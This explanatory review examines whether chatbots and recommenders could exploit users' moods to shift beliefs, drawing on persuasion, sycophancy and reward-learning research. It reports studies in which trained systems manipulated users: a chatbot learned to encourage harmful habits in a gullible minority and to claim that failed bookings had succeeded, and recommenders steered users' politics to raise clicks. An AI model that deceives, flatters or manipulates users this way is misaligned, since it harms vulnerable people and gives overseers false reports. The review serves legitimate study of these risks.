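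The comparison chatbot could still pick up feelings from what people said, so it was not fully blind to mood either. In the PAIR trial, a general-purpose language model judged valence fairly well from words alone. The experiment therefore estimates the effect of giving an ordinary chatbot people's bodily signals and an instruction to use them.

After the disclosure, participants rated the chatbot as less persuasive, and the advantage from the signals shrank to 0.33 points, which is not clearly different from zero. The study found no matching change in how far their opinions moved. The disclosure may not explain the lower ratings, because the conversations after it always came last, and tiredness or familiarity could also have lowered them. A study of 24 people could also easily miss a change in how far opinions moved, so the result doesn't show that the warning failed to protect participants.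 The warning may also have been hard to use. One participant knew about the signals but said, "I couldn't really tell what it was doing with it."

### How a user's mood changes the answer

Unlike that chatbot, an ordinary assistant isn't instructed to persuade, but a user's mood can still change what it tells them. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) used a language model to rewrite 3,667 replies from real ChatGPT conversations in a warmer style without changing their content. They trained five models on the rewritten replies and compared each model with its original version. The test questions had known answers and covered trivia, medicine, common misconceptions and conspiracy theories.

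The warm models gave wrong answers 7.4 percentage points more often on average. The gap grew to 11.9 points when the user expressed sadness alongside the question, and narrowed to 5.2 points when the user expressed admiration for the model. Anger and happiness did not detectably change it.

Warm models were also more sycophantic, meaning more likely to agree with the user at the expense of accuracy. When users stated a false belief, such as that London is the capital of France, the warm models' error rate was 11 percentage points higher than the originals'. When users also expressed an emotion, the gap was only slightly larger, at 12.1 points, so the false belief seems to account for most of it.

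To check whether warmth was responsible, Ibrahim and colleagues trained three of the models in the same way to reply in a cold, blunt style. The cold models' error rates ranged from 13 points below the originals' to 3 points above. Instructing a model to be warm had similar effects to training it to be warm, but they were weaker and less consistent. The study first circulated in 2025, and *Nature* published it in April 2026. Its models date from 2024, so the gaps may differ in current ones.

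A sad user and a neutral user can ask the same question and get answers of different accuracy, so the model is adapting the substance of its reply to mood. No users took part in the study, so it cannot show that anyone believed the wrong answers. If people did believe them, a sycophantic model would mostly strengthen beliefs they already held. For example, if someone who has lost a job writes while feeling low that no one over fifty ever gets hired again, the model would be more likely to agree.

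A user's mood seems to affect models much less when they have had no extra warmth training. In *Do Emotions in Prompts Matter?*, Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested three ordinary models on questions from six standard tests, adding a sentence that expressed one of six emotions before each question. Accuracy usually changed only slightly, though results varied more on questions about social situations. On medical questions, stronger wording ("extremely sad" instead of "sad") made little further difference. The prompts also stated no false beliefs for the models to agree with. A user's sadness may therefore matter mainly when a developer has already pushed the model towards pleasing people, which would fit the wider gap between warm and original models that Ibrahim and colleagues found for sad users.

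Giving a model more information about a user can also make it more agreeable, depending on the model's role. Kelley and Riedl (2026), in *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence*, gave nine models invented user profiles with details such as age, job and personality. Another model then compared each reply with one written without a profile. When users asked for personal advice, the models with a profile comforted them more but also challenged them more. The judging model rated the reply with a profile as more emotionally validating in 66 per cent of pairs and as more accepting of how the user had framed the problem in only 27 per cent, where 50 per cent would mean no difference.

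In debates, the models gave way more easily. When the user only said that they strongly disagreed, the reply with a profile was more open to the user's view in 73 per cent of pairs. Kelley and Riedl also ran ten-round debates between two copies of one model. Giving the defending copy a profile of its opponent did not make it change sides more often unless the opponent also filled its arguments with personal experience.

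The profiles in this study described fixed traits, and the users were simulated. Still, people often mention a mood as part of a personal story, and personal stories were what made the model give way in the long debates. The advice results also show that a model can be gentler without agreeing more, so a kind reply to a sad user does not have to be less accurate.

### Systems that create a mood

A system that can change a person's mood does not have to wait for one that suits its message. *Personalized Emotional Intelligence in Generative AI through Symbolic Affective Reasoning* (Lin and Zhang, 2026) describes EROS, a program that edits a photograph to make a particular viewer feel better or worse. In one example, it turned a bright field of flowers into a barren landscape. If an edit fails, EROS uses the viewer's feedback to try again, and it keeps a record of what works on that person.

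According to viewers, EROS's first edit produced the intended feeling 74.9 per cent of the time, and the success rate rose to 98.7 per cent within five attempts. Repeated attempts alone could explain this increase, even if EROS learned nothing about what moves each viewer. If every attempt had the same 74.9 per cent chance of success, at least one of five would succeed 99.9 per cent of the time. The study's six experiments, with 296 people in all, measured responses to images and did not measure beliefs.

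In *Regressor-Guided Image Editing Shifts Emotion and Disengagement Timing in Social Media*, Gebhardt, Willardt and colleagues (2025) toned down the emotion in images to help people spend less time online. Their most effective method altered facial expressions, added clothing and made people look older. In a test with 56 people, the edited images came across as more neutral without looking worse. The researchers then fixed their predictions in advance and ran a larger experiment with 188 people. Those who saw the edited images did not spend less time in the feed overall. Among people who left the feed, those who had seen edited images tended to leave earlier, but that analysis was not part of the original plan.

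In *The Bots of Persuasion*, Genç, Niforatos and colleagues (2026) had 360 people each chat for three minutes with one of eight versions of a chatbot raising money for an invented wildlife charity. Four versions were optimistic and told success stories, and four were pessimistic and focused on loss and death. Participants then decided how much of a virtual €10 to donate.

People who talked to a pessimistic chatbot felt worse afterwards, by 1.85 points on a pictorial scale of how pleasant or unpleasant they felt, and trusted the chatbot slightly less. Yet they donated slightly more, though this difference was only borderline statistically significant, and donations did not differ reliably among the eight versions.

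Genç and colleagues warn that pessimistic language could exploit people by triggering negative feelings that make them comply, but their data give some reason to doubt this explanation. Across participants, donations were €0.52 higher for each extra point of valence (how positive a person felt). On that pattern alone, making people feel 1.85 points worse should have lowered donations by nearly €1 per person. If pessimism did raise donations, it may have done so by making the animals' need seem more urgent, despite worsening people's mood. None of these systems read the person's mood first, so the results show only that software can change feelings and that any effect on decisions is much harder to detect.

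### The dispute over tailoring

Adapting a message to someone's mood is one way of tailoring it to the person. Researchers have studied tailoring to personality, demographics and political views far more often, and they disagree about how much it adds to a message's persuasiveness.

In *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale*, Matz, Teeny and colleagues (2024) found across four studies with 1,788 participants that messages ChatGPT wrote to match a reader's psychological profile had more influence than messages without such matching. In *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting*, people likewise rated real political ads from Facebook as more persuasive when the ads suited their openness to experience, a personality trait. But a higher rating does not show that an ad changed anyone's opinion. One participant in the heart-rate experiment thought the chatbot's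 points were quite valid but did not change his or her mind.

The best-known positive result has weakened since publication. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) had 900 people debate either another person or GPT-4. In some debates, the opponent received demographic facts about the participant. When GPT-4 had these facts, participants' odds of agreeing more with their opponent afterwards were 81.2 per cent higher than in debates between people.

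That comparison changes both the kind of opponent and the personal information. The effect of tailoring alone is the difference between GPT-4 with the facts and GPT-4 without them. The original article described that difference as statistically significant, but Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2026), in *Author Correction*, reported a calculation error. The facts raised the odds by an estimated 48.7 per cent, with a confidence interval from −2.9 to +127.6 per cent. The best estimate is still a sizeable gain, but the data are also consistent with no gain. It is also uncertain whether GPT-4 is more persuasive than people when neither has the facts. In an early version of the study with 820 participants, *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models* (2024), its lead was 21.3 per cent and could have been due to chance.

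In *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, a large experiment from 2024, Kobi Hackenburg and Helen Margetts found that GPT-4's political messages were persuasive, but no more so when tailored to the reader. Jacob Teeny and Sandra Matz cautioned that this was not conclusive evidence that AI cannot improve tailoring. Hackenburg and Margetts agreed in *Reply to Teeny and Matz* (2024). They had tested one model with one kind of prompt, and thought their result might be a lower bound.

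*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), a much larger study, has since measured the gain. In it, 76,977 adults in the United Kingdom each discussed a political issue with one of 19 language models, and rated their agreement with statements on a percentage scale before and after the conversation. The researchers tailored the conversations by putting the person's initial opinion and reasons into the prompt, by training models on such information together with demographic and political facts, or by using all of it to pick the most persuasive of several possible replies.

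On average, tailoring added 0.43 points, and no tailoring method added more than 1 point. A basic instruction to be as persuasive as possible moved people by 8.34 points, and telling the model to use facts and evidence moved them 2.29 points more. Each additional factual claim in a conversation was associated with about 0.30 points more persuasion, so the average gain from tailoring was roughly the same as the gain associated with one and a half extra claims. Some techniques from psychology, such as recasting an argument in moral terms, did worse than the basic instruction. The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate.

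These results cast doubt on the size of the effect in the heart-rate experiment. That effect, 0.57 points on a scale from 1 to 7, is about 9.5 per cent of the scale's length. In the study by Hackenburg and colleagues, an entire conversation with one of the leading models of the time moved people by 8.6 to 11.8 points out of 100, compared with no persuasive conversation. The comparison is rough because the topics and scales differ, but heart-rate data and an instruction about tone seem unlikely to add as much as the whole argument does. Small studies that find an effect often overestimate it, and the lower end of Wei and colleagues' confidence interval, about 1 per cent of the scale, would fit the larger study much better.

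It may also be hard to persuade people about politics by tailoring messages to them. Rahman, Cowan and Desai (2026), in *Annie, Are You Okay?*, asked 240 people to rank three pharmaceutical stocks, none of them clearly the best, discuss them with an AI and rank them again. The AI argued for a ranking the researchers had assigned in advance. For some participants it matched its style to their personality, and for some it framed its arguments around their circumstances and values. The recommendation and the evidence stayed the same.

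When the AI tailored its framing, the share of participants who reconsidered their ranking rose from 35.0 to 59.2 per cent, and the odds of greater movement towards its recommendation about doubled. Matching the style did not reliably change participants' rankings. Participants noticed the tailored framing and said they felt more influenced, but they did not rate the AI as more correct, likeable or trustworthy. A company that relied on satisfaction ratings to detect undue influence would therefore have missed the effect.

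Demographic facts do little in political arguments, but the framing may have worked here because a person's values are relevant to how much risk they should take with their savings. By the same reasoning, mood could matter most in decisions where people ask themselves how they feel about the options, while matching only the tone of a message to someone's mood seems less promising.

### Do findings about traits apply to moods?

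Most research on tailoring matches messages to characteristics that change slowly or not at all. *How topic content shapes LLM personality-tailored persuasion* gives the usual explanation for why this persuades people, which is that a message aligned with someone's enduring traits feels more relevant and makes them think of themselves. Matching a passing mood may not have this effect. Feeling anxious for an evening does not make pension reform more relevant to someone's life, though it may change how likely a bad outcome seems.

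Moods are also harder to use because a system has to read them again each time. Suppose it has two versions of a message, one for each of two moods, and the version that fits is *g* points more persuasive than the other. A mood-blind system that picks a version at random is right half of the time. If a mood-reading system is right with probability *p*, its average gain over the random choice is:

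*gain = g × (p − ½)*

If *g* were 2 points (an invented figure), a system that read moods perfectly would gain 1 point over one that guesses. PAIR distinguished high from low valence correctly 78 per cent of the time, which would give a gain of 0.56 points. It was right 62 per cent of the time about arousal, which a system needs to tell sad users from angry ones, and that would give a gain of only 0.24 points. These gains would be smaller when measured against a mood-blind system that always sent the version for the more common mood, because that system would do better than chance.

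The studies of traits could also underestimate the effect of adapting to mood. A chatbot without a profile still learns about people from their replies, so an experiment measures only what the profile adds. The problem is worse for moods, because people reveal them as they talk. Some of a generic chatbot's apparent persuasiveness may come from responding to how the person seems to feel.

The most important difference may be timing. In the tailoring experiments, people received the message whenever they took part, but a system that follows someone's mood can wait for a better moment. If anxious people give more weight to bad news, as in Garrett and colleagues' experiment, sending a warning about job losses when they are anxious might change more minds than any rewording would. No experiment has yet tested whether a chatbot or feed becomes more persuasive by choosing its moment.

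## Why might a system learn to exploit moods when nobody asked it to?

The third claim in the chain, that systems have reason to use mood for influence, does not depend on a company telling a feed to wait for a user's bad evenings, though one could. Developers rarely write a recommender's or chatbot's behaviour by hand. They choose a number to maximise, such as clicks or approving reactions, and training favours whatever behaviour raises it. If exploiting people's low moods raises that number, the system may learn to do it without anyone having thought of it.

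### Learning from reward

Reinforcement learning is training by trial and error. The system observes a situation, takes an action and receives a reward, which is a number the developers define. In a video feed, the situation might be what the user has watched lately, the action might be showing a particular clip next, and the reward might be one point if the user watches it to the end. Over many rounds, training makes the system more likely to take actions that were followed by more reward.

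Developers also choose how much later rewards count. The quantity to maximise is usually

*return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …*

where *r₀* is the immediate reward, *r₁* the next one, and so on. The discount factor *γ* lies between 0 and 1. If it is 0, only the immediate reward counts and the policy is myopic. If it is close to 1, the policy has a long horizon.

The horizon matters because content can change people. If a clip makes someone more likely to watch similar clips next week, a long-horizon policy is rewarded for that and a myopic one isn't. The long-horizon policy therefore benefits from any change in users that increases later rewards. Clicks can rise because a system serves people's existing interests better or because it has given them interests that are easier to serve, and a reward based on clicks doesn't separate the two.

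### Ninety days with one user

Suppose a feed can show a user either balanced content or grievance content, such as the clips about a rigged economy. The numbers in this example are invented. The user's mood is low on 30 per cent of days. Balanced content gets 1.0 unit of engagement a day in any mood. Grievance content gets 0.95 on low days and 0.8 on others, so it is the worse choice on any single day. But it may also convert the user, who from then on sees the world in terms of grievance and produces 1.5 units of engagement a day. The chance of conversion is 10 per cent when the feed shows grievance content on a low day and 0.2 per cent on any other day.

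A myopic policy compares 1.0 with 0.95 or 0.8 and never shows grievance content to an unconverted user. A long-horizon policy also counts what conversion is worth. A user converted at the start yields about 16 units more over the 90 days than one the policy still has to convert. On an early low day, grievance content therefore costs 0.05 units and brings an expected gain of about 1.6. On other days it costs 0.2 and brings about 0.03, so the policy shows balanced content instead. The daily chance of conversion is 0.3 × 0.1, or 3 per cent, and the share of users converted by the end is

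*1 − 0.97⁹⁰ ≈ 0.94*

A long-horizon policy would do nearly as well without reading mood, because it could show grievance content almost every day and reach users on their low days by chance.

| Policy | When it shows grievance content to an unconverted user | Users converted after 90 days | Engagement per user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic | Never | 0% | 90 |
| Long-horizon, reads mood | On low days | 94% | 119 |
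| Long-horizon, mood-blind | Every day except the last ten | 92% | 115 |

With these numbers, the long horizon accounts for nearly all of the conversion. Reading mood changes conversion by only about 2 percentage points compared with the mood-blind system. Mood matters much more when conversion yields less. If a converted user yielded 1.05 units a day instead of 1.5, a mood-blind policy would lose more on ordinary days than it could win back and would convert nobody, while a policy that read mood would still convert about 91 per cent.

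The example assumes that conversion is possible and permanent, and that the system has already learned the odds.

### Hidden incentives

Making every system myopic seems like an easy solution, and *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) tests whether it works. In the paper's terms, an incentive for a behaviour is present if the behaviour would improve performance, and hidden if the system would not learn it even with unlimited experience. In the 90-day example, the incentive to convert users is always present, but myopic training hides it.

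One test by Krueger and colleagues uses a game in which a program plays against its own previous move. Cooperating subtracts half a point now and adds one point to the next round's reward. A program trained only on the immediate reward should never cooperate, and with ordinary myopic training it almost never did. The researchers then added an outer loop that trained many copies of the program and regularly replaced the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. The reward stayed the same, but copies that happened to cooperate tended to score higher, so the outer loop kept them, and the programs often learned to cooperate. Even without an outer loop, a common method called Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action, failed the test in three of five runs with *γ* set to 0.

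They also simulated a news recommender. Showing an article always increased the user's interest in its topic, and people used the service more when it showed them what they liked. With the outer loop, the recommender became accurate sooner, and users' interests changed faster and further. Interests would have shifted without the outer loop too, so the result concerns only how much it added. It added to the shift only once recommenders were about 60 per cent accurate, which suggests that a system may look safe because it is still too weak to have this effect.

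Companies run something like an outer loop whenever they try two versions of a product on different users and keep the more engaging one. In the 90-day example, a version that showed grievance content on low days would catch up with the myopic version by the third day and lead by about 3 per cent after a week. A company running a seven-day test would keep it, even if no part of the software optimised for anything beyond the next clip. But someone would first have to build that version, deliberately or by accident.

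Tests of this length are normal practice. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta developed its social chatbots for Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger through 15 versions. The company compared eight of these versions with a baseline in seven-day tests on real users. Seven increased engagement, one by as much as 19.4 per cent on a measure of engagement depth. These results show that the selection loop exists, but not that it has ever selected for changing users' beliefs.

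### User tampering

Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, traced two causal paths by which a recommendation can affect later engagement. It can raise engagement directly because the user likes it, and it can change the user's opinions, which then change what the user clicks on. The recommender observes only the clicks. In their example, two students have clicked on the same three articles about student politics, Alice because politics interests her and Bob because his friends are in the photographs. The system has identical records for both, but probably only Alice would click on an article about national politics.

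Under one definition, a system exploits user tampering if its policy differs from the one the same training would have produced in a world where recommendations had no effect on users. This is a precise baseline for an induced shift, but nobody can create that world with real people.

In a simulation, a recommender made 30 recommendations to each user, choosing each time among left-wing, centrist and right-wing articles. A strongly left-wing user, for example, started with a 40 per cent chance of clicking on a left-wing article and a 10 per cent chance of clicking on any other. Seeing articles from the opposing side made partisan users more likely to click on their own side's, up to a limit of 75 per cent. The researchers based this effect on studies in which exposure to opposing views increased polarisation.

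The recommender, which was trained by Q-learning, went through three phases with left-wing users. It first showed them mostly centrist and left-wing articles, which revealed their politics. Then it showed them mostly right-wing articles, although few users clicked on them. By the second half of the interaction, the users had become more left-wing, and it showed them mostly left-wing articles. It did the reverse with right-wing users. It did not steer centrists, since nothing it showed them would have made them click more. The pattern also appeared with users who were not part of its training.

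A crude comparison policy, which recommended at random for a while and then stuck with the most-clicked source, earned rewards similar to the trained system's. Kasirzadeh and Evans find this worrying because training repeatedly produced tampering even though a harmless policy did about as well. The result also suggests that a developer could sometimes rule out tampering without losing much engagement.

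The simulation is evidence that training can produce such a strategy if users can be influenced that way. It can't show that real people can be, because the researchers built that susceptibility into the simulated users. It also treats opinions, preferences and beliefs as one thing and represents them as chances of clicking. The simulation doesn't include moods, but a mood that made users easier to change could signal when to act, as the early clicks do.

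### Do deployed recommenders look that far ahead?

Many recommenders still take little account of long-term effects. *Impatient Bandits* (2025) notes that developers often optimise them for short-term measures of success, even when people use them for years. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (Wang, Ryzner and colleagues, 2026) explains why, based on Pinterest's experience. Whether someone comes back next month is a sparse and delayed signal, and it's hard to tell which of hundreds of recommendations affected that.

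At Pinterest, Wang and colleagues looked for behaviour within a single visit that predicts whether people come back. They studied people who had barely used the service for two weeks, about 4 per cent of whom went on to use it regularly. Saving images predicted regular use, as did moving from one image to a chain of related ones, which the company calls a "rabbit hole". People who browsed many topics superficially were less likely to become regular users, once the team accounted for how much they had seen. The team then added the behaviours that predicted regular use to the reward of ordinary ranking models, and Pinterest now uses the method in its home feed, search and notifications.

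A model trained this way need not plan months ahead, because engineers reward it for user behaviour that stands in for long-term results. This gives it some of the incentive to influence people over the long term. But it earns reward only for influence that changes the behaviour the engineers chose, so it would earn nothing for slowly changing people's beliefs if their saving and browsing stayed the same.

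Other companies optimise for the long term more directly. According to *Impatient Bandits*, Spotify predicts the listening habits a recommendation will lead to over months. The Chinese video company Kuaishou has used reinforcement learning to value lasting relationships between users and creators. *Reinforce Lifelong Interaction Value of User-Author Pairs for Large-Scale Recommendation Systems* (2025) describes a test on a fifth of Kuaishou's short-video users, in which average watch time rose by 0.131 per cent and the share of users returning each week by 0.021 per cent.

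Kuaishou regards even that as a large gain for a service of its size. *ConAlign* (2026), which describes a different change to the company's recommender, reports 0.069 per cent more daily users and calls such figures notoriously difficult to improve. *SaFRO* (2026), on Kuaishou's search function, says that past data cannot show how a new policy would affect whether people return, so companies commonly rely on simulated users. A policy trained on simulated users can exploit only the human weaknesses included in the simulation.

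The small gains are some evidence that most people are not easy to change. In the 90-day example, the long-horizon policy earned 32 per cent more than the myopic one. If most people were as easy to change as this example assumes, long-horizon training should have raised earnings by much more than a tenth of a per cent, unless earlier versions had already exploited most of the effect. But a rise of 32 per cent for one user in 250, with no change for anyone else, would also raise the average by about 0.13 per cent, so a small average gain does not rule out large effects on a few people.

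### Approval within one conversation

A chatbot can learn harmful behaviour from users' immediate rewards, without optimising over a long horizon. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) ran the main experiment on this in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They had Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model with safety training, talk to users played by other language models. They trained it on the conversations that got a thumbs-up or a thumbs-down, collected new conversations with the updated model, and repeated the process. Each conversation lasted only one or two turns.

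The experiments used four settings. In one, simulated users told a chatbot therapist about a temptation such as drugs or violence. In another, an assistant tried to book a ticket, but the booking tool failed without the user seeing it. In the other two, users sought advice on a risky decision or asked about politics. At first, all users gave feedback that the model could exploit, for example by approving of replies that encouraged a harmful habit. Within a few rounds of training, the model learned to encourage such habits, claim that failed bookings had succeeded and agree with extreme political views.

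Williams and colleagues then repeated the therapy experiment with only 2 per cent of users exploitable. These users' background descriptions suggested that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, while the other users' descriptions suggested that they were independent. The model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in the 2 per cent and kept giving everyone else appropriate advice. In one comparison, two users who differed only in these traits received opposite kinds of reply. The targeting persisted even when the descriptions did not call anyone gullible. On standard tests of sycophancy and toxic language, the model scored no worse than before training.

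The cue in this experiment was a lasting trait. But training will teach a model to use any cue that predicts approval, so if people want agreement more when they are miserable, signs of misery would work too. The warm models that Ibrahim and colleagues tested made more errors with sad users, which fits this idea. Nobody has yet repeated the 2 per cent experiment with moods.

The experiment's incentive also differed from the one in the 90-day example. Most of the reward came from telling users what they already wanted to hear, so any lasting change in their beliefs would be a side effect rather than the source of the reward. The advice setting is closer to real influence, because its users were undecided and many more of them chose the harmful action after training. However, the researchers call that setting unrealistic, because the simulated users had a good experience after the harmful choice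 and then rated the chatbot more highly. They also tried training over conversations of up to ten steps, but the training was unstable and produced no clear increase in harm. The results therefore support the argument about immediate approval but provide little evidence about planning over months.

### From simulated users to real ones

Williams and colleagues used simulated users and wrote the exploitable users' weaknesses themselves. They think it is enough for a small minority of real people to give similar feedback. *Moloch's Bargain* (2025) extended the finding to sales, elections and social media. Models that became better at winning over an audience also behaved worse, but those audiences were simulated too.

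Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained Meta's assistant partly on "Love" reactions, a heart emoji that real users gave to about one message in a thousand. They trained a model to predict these reactions and used its predictions as part of the assistant's reward, weighting them differently in different versions. They tested each version on at least a million prompts.

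| Weight on predicted Love reactions | Change in Love reactions | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (baseline) | (baseline) | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The assistant became more cheerful, and Love reactions rose most in role-play, relationship support and companionship. Because people often leave a Love reaction at the end of a pleasant chat, the most strongly trained version also learned to say goodbye unprompted, sometimes turn after turn. The model that predicted the reactions was also poor at telling true replies from false ones.

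So approval from real people changes how a chatbot behaves, especially in emotional conversations. But the main change was in tone, and the company counted users' reactions without measuring their beliefs. The goodbyes also show that rewarding approval doesn't always favour longer use.

A larger study suggests that approval can favour replies that risk distorting users' beliefs. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude. Fewer than one in a thousand carried a severe risk of giving the user a distorted picture of reality, for instance by confirming that others were persecuting them. In a separate set of conversations that users had chosen to rate, those with a moderate or severe risk of distorting beliefs, value judgements or actions received a thumbs-up more often than average. Risk was also higher when users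 showed signs of vulnerability, such as a personal crisis. A model trained to score replies for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness sometimes gave the riskier reply a higher score too. The study is observational, so it can't show that training on approval caused any of this, but training a system on those ratings alone would push it towards the riskier replies.

Researchers have also made emotion itself the reward. In *RLVER*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2025) trained a small model in conversations of up to ten turns with a simulated user, and the reward was the user's final emotional state, scored from 0 to 100. The model's score on a test of emotional support rose from 13.3 to 79.2, close to the best commercial models of the time. Making people feel better is a reasonable aim for such a chatbot, but when comfort and accuracy conflict, a reward based on feelings favours comfort unless the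 user objects to the inaccuracy.

Companies do not necessarily train on approval so directly. Nie and colleagues found that signals from users were noisy even after heavy filtering, and relied mainly on trained annotators' judgements. They kept only two user signals, a thumbs-up and whether the person continued the conversation within ten minutes, and used predictions of these signals to select training examples.

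### Training remedies and their costs

A short horizon removes the incentive in the 90-day example, but the company loses 29 of its 119 units. Users can lose out too. A music app with a short horizon gets no credit for introducing someone to a composer they will love in a month, and Wang and colleagues cite work suggesting that pursuing immediate engagement makes feeds more uniform and drives people away. A short horizon also doesn't help when the immediate reward is itself the problem, as with a chatbot trained on thumbs-up ratings.

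Krueger and colleagues proposed context swapping to stop an outer loop from restoring the incentive. Several copies of a system rotate among separate groups of users, so a copy that changes one group has moved to another before it can benefit. This nearly eliminated the unwanted behaviour in their simple tests but did not work well in the simulated news recommender.

*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (2022) takes a more selective approach. Developers mark part of the world, such as users' preferences, as delicate, and train the system only on the reward that its actions produce without going through that part. In the 90-day example, the feed would get credit for the engagement a clip would have earned if the user's outlook had been unaffected. Grievance content would then be worth 0.95 or 0.8 against 1.0, however far ahead the policy looked. The feed could still plan in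 other ways, such as varying topics to keep people from getting bored.

This requires a causal model of how content changes people and how those changes affect their clicks, and no company can observe a user's outlook directly. Kasirzadeh and Evans raise a related difficulty with scoring recommendations against a fixed model of the user. Someone who becomes interested in politics independently of the feed would keep getting too little political content. Separating such changes from those the feed causes means estimating a policy's effects before deployment, which is a problem for auditing. A system trained this way is also not rewarded for changing people for the better.

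Even a system with no incentive to change people may change them by accident. *Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations* (Dean and Morgenstern, 2022) models people's tastes as moving towards items they like and away from items they dislike. Suppose someone's liking for an item is 0.1 on a scale from −1 to 1, and each viewing has a 5 per cent pull. After 90 recommendations of that item, the liking would be 0.99, without any planning by the system. Dean and Morgenstern propose that systems instead aim to keep preferences close to where they started by recommending a mix of items. This method needs a varied enough catalogue and good knowledge of the user's initial preferences, and it assumes that those are the ones worth preserving.

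Williams and colleagues tried two remedies in chatbots. Adding ordinary safety examples, up to 75 per cent of the training data, reduced the harmful behaviour only a little. It also improved the model's scores on standard tests, which made the problem harder to notice. Having a second model remove harmful conversations from the training data worked better in some settings. But in the booking task, the assistant stopped lying about failed bookings and began to talk users out of travelling instead, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather.

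A simpler option is to base the reward on judgements by people other than the user. A model usually has no information about the paid annotator who will judge its reply, so it can't learn to agree more on that annotator's bad days. It could still learn to exploit weaknesses that most annotators share. Annotators also cost money, and as Han and colleagues point out, their judgements may not match what ordinary users want.

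## Can small daily influences add up over months?

Even a system with a strong incentive to exploit low moods would have little influence on beliefs over months if each evening's effect faded within days. The fourth claim in the chain, that the effects last or accumulate, depends on how quickly a change in belief fades and whether it leads people to seek out more of the content that caused it.

### A simple equation for drift

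Take the feed user who lost a job, and suppose the feed shows clips about a rigged economy on some of the evenings when the user feels low. Let *d(t)* be the drift on day *t*. This is the distance between what the user believes and what the same user would have believed with a mood-blind feed, in points on a scale from 0 to 100. The simplest model of how it changes from day to day is

*d(t+1) = (r + g) × d(t) + q × δ*

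The retention *r* is the share of one day's drift that survives until the next. The push *δ* is how far the feed moves the belief on a day when it exploits a low mood, and *q* is the share of days when it does so. The feedback *g* comes from the user's own later choices. Someone who has become slightly more convinced that the economy is rigged may click on more such clips, follow the people who make them or ask a chatbot leading questions. Each of these restores some of the belief that would otherwise have faded. Some feed experiments have found lasting changes in whom users follow.

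The numbers here are invented. Let *r* be 0.95, *q* 0.3 and *δ* 0.2 points, so that the average push is 0.06 points a day. For comparison, personal information added 0.43 points to the effect of a whole conversation in the 2025 study by Hackenburg and colleagues. Without feedback, drift grows until the daily loss of 5 per cent equals the daily gain of 0.06 points, which happens at 1.2 points. In general,

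*ceiling = q × δ ÷ (1 − r − g)*

If *g* is 0.04, the user loses only a net 1 per cent of the drift each day, and the ceiling rises to 6 points. At 0.05, feedback replaces everything the user forgets, so there is no ceiling.

| Feedback *g* | After 7 days | After 7 weeks | After 90 days | After a year | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.36 | 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| 0.04 | 0.41 | 2.3 | 3.6 | 5.8 | 6 |
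| 0.05 | 0.42 | 2.9 | 5.4 | 21.9 | None |

With *g* at 0.06, drift would pass 100 points, the limit of the scale, before the end of the year. Something must stop it earlier in real people, so the equation can describe only the early part of the drift.

After a week the three cases look almost the same. Suppose unrelated events change people's answers by about 15 points (one standard deviation) during a study. To have an 80 per cent chance of telling the 0.04 case from the case without feedback, researchers would need about 1.7 million people per group after a week, but only about 620 after 90 days. A seven-day test like those Meta ran on its chatbots therefore can't show whether a small effect will level off or keep growing. It also isn't safe to multiply a one-week effect by the number of weeks, because without feedback most of the growth is over within two months.

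The equation also assumes that every push goes the same way. A feed rewarded for engagement is not rewarded for favouring one belief, and might show the same user hopeful clips on other evenings. If seven pushes in ten strengthened the belief that the economy is rigged and three weakened it, the average push would shrink to 0.024 points a day, and the ceiling without feedback would fall to about 0.5.

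### How long persuasion lasts

No study has measured how much of a shift in beliefs caused by mood-adaptive content lasts. The closest evidence comes from follow-ups with people who had a single conversation with a chatbot instructed to persuade them.

The longest follow-up is in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026). Participants discussed a British policy question by text with an AI or with a human persuader, such as a champion debater or a professional canvasser. In September 2026, 2,782 of them rated the same policies again, 5 to 10 months later (median 10 months). Compared with a non-political chat, the AI had moved people by 12.9 percentage points at first and by 1.9 points at the follow-up (95 per cent confidence interval 0.4 to 3.3). The human persuaders' effect fell from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is not clearly different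 from zero. In a separate experiment, the AI also raised people's donations to a charity, but the researchers detected no effect on a new donation about four and a half months later.

In the 2025 study by Hackenburg and colleagues, 36 to 42 per cent of GPT-4o's effect on political opinions remained after a month. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025), chatbots argued for Kamala Harris or Donald Trump before the 2024 election. The initial effects were modest. According to Waldron (2026), in *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters*, the pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters by 3.9 points out of 100, and the pro-Trump chatbot moved likely Harris voters by 1.5.

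More than a month later, about a third of the change in candidate preference remained. Lin and colleagues estimated this by checking how far each person's immediate change predicted their later one. This method is more precise than comparing the two groups again, but it would also count any lasting change that the chatbot hadn't caused. Comparing the groups directly gave 26 per cent, but the difference between them could have been due to chance. If the 16 per cent of participants who did not return had all gone back to their old views, the one-third estimate would fall to a quarter.

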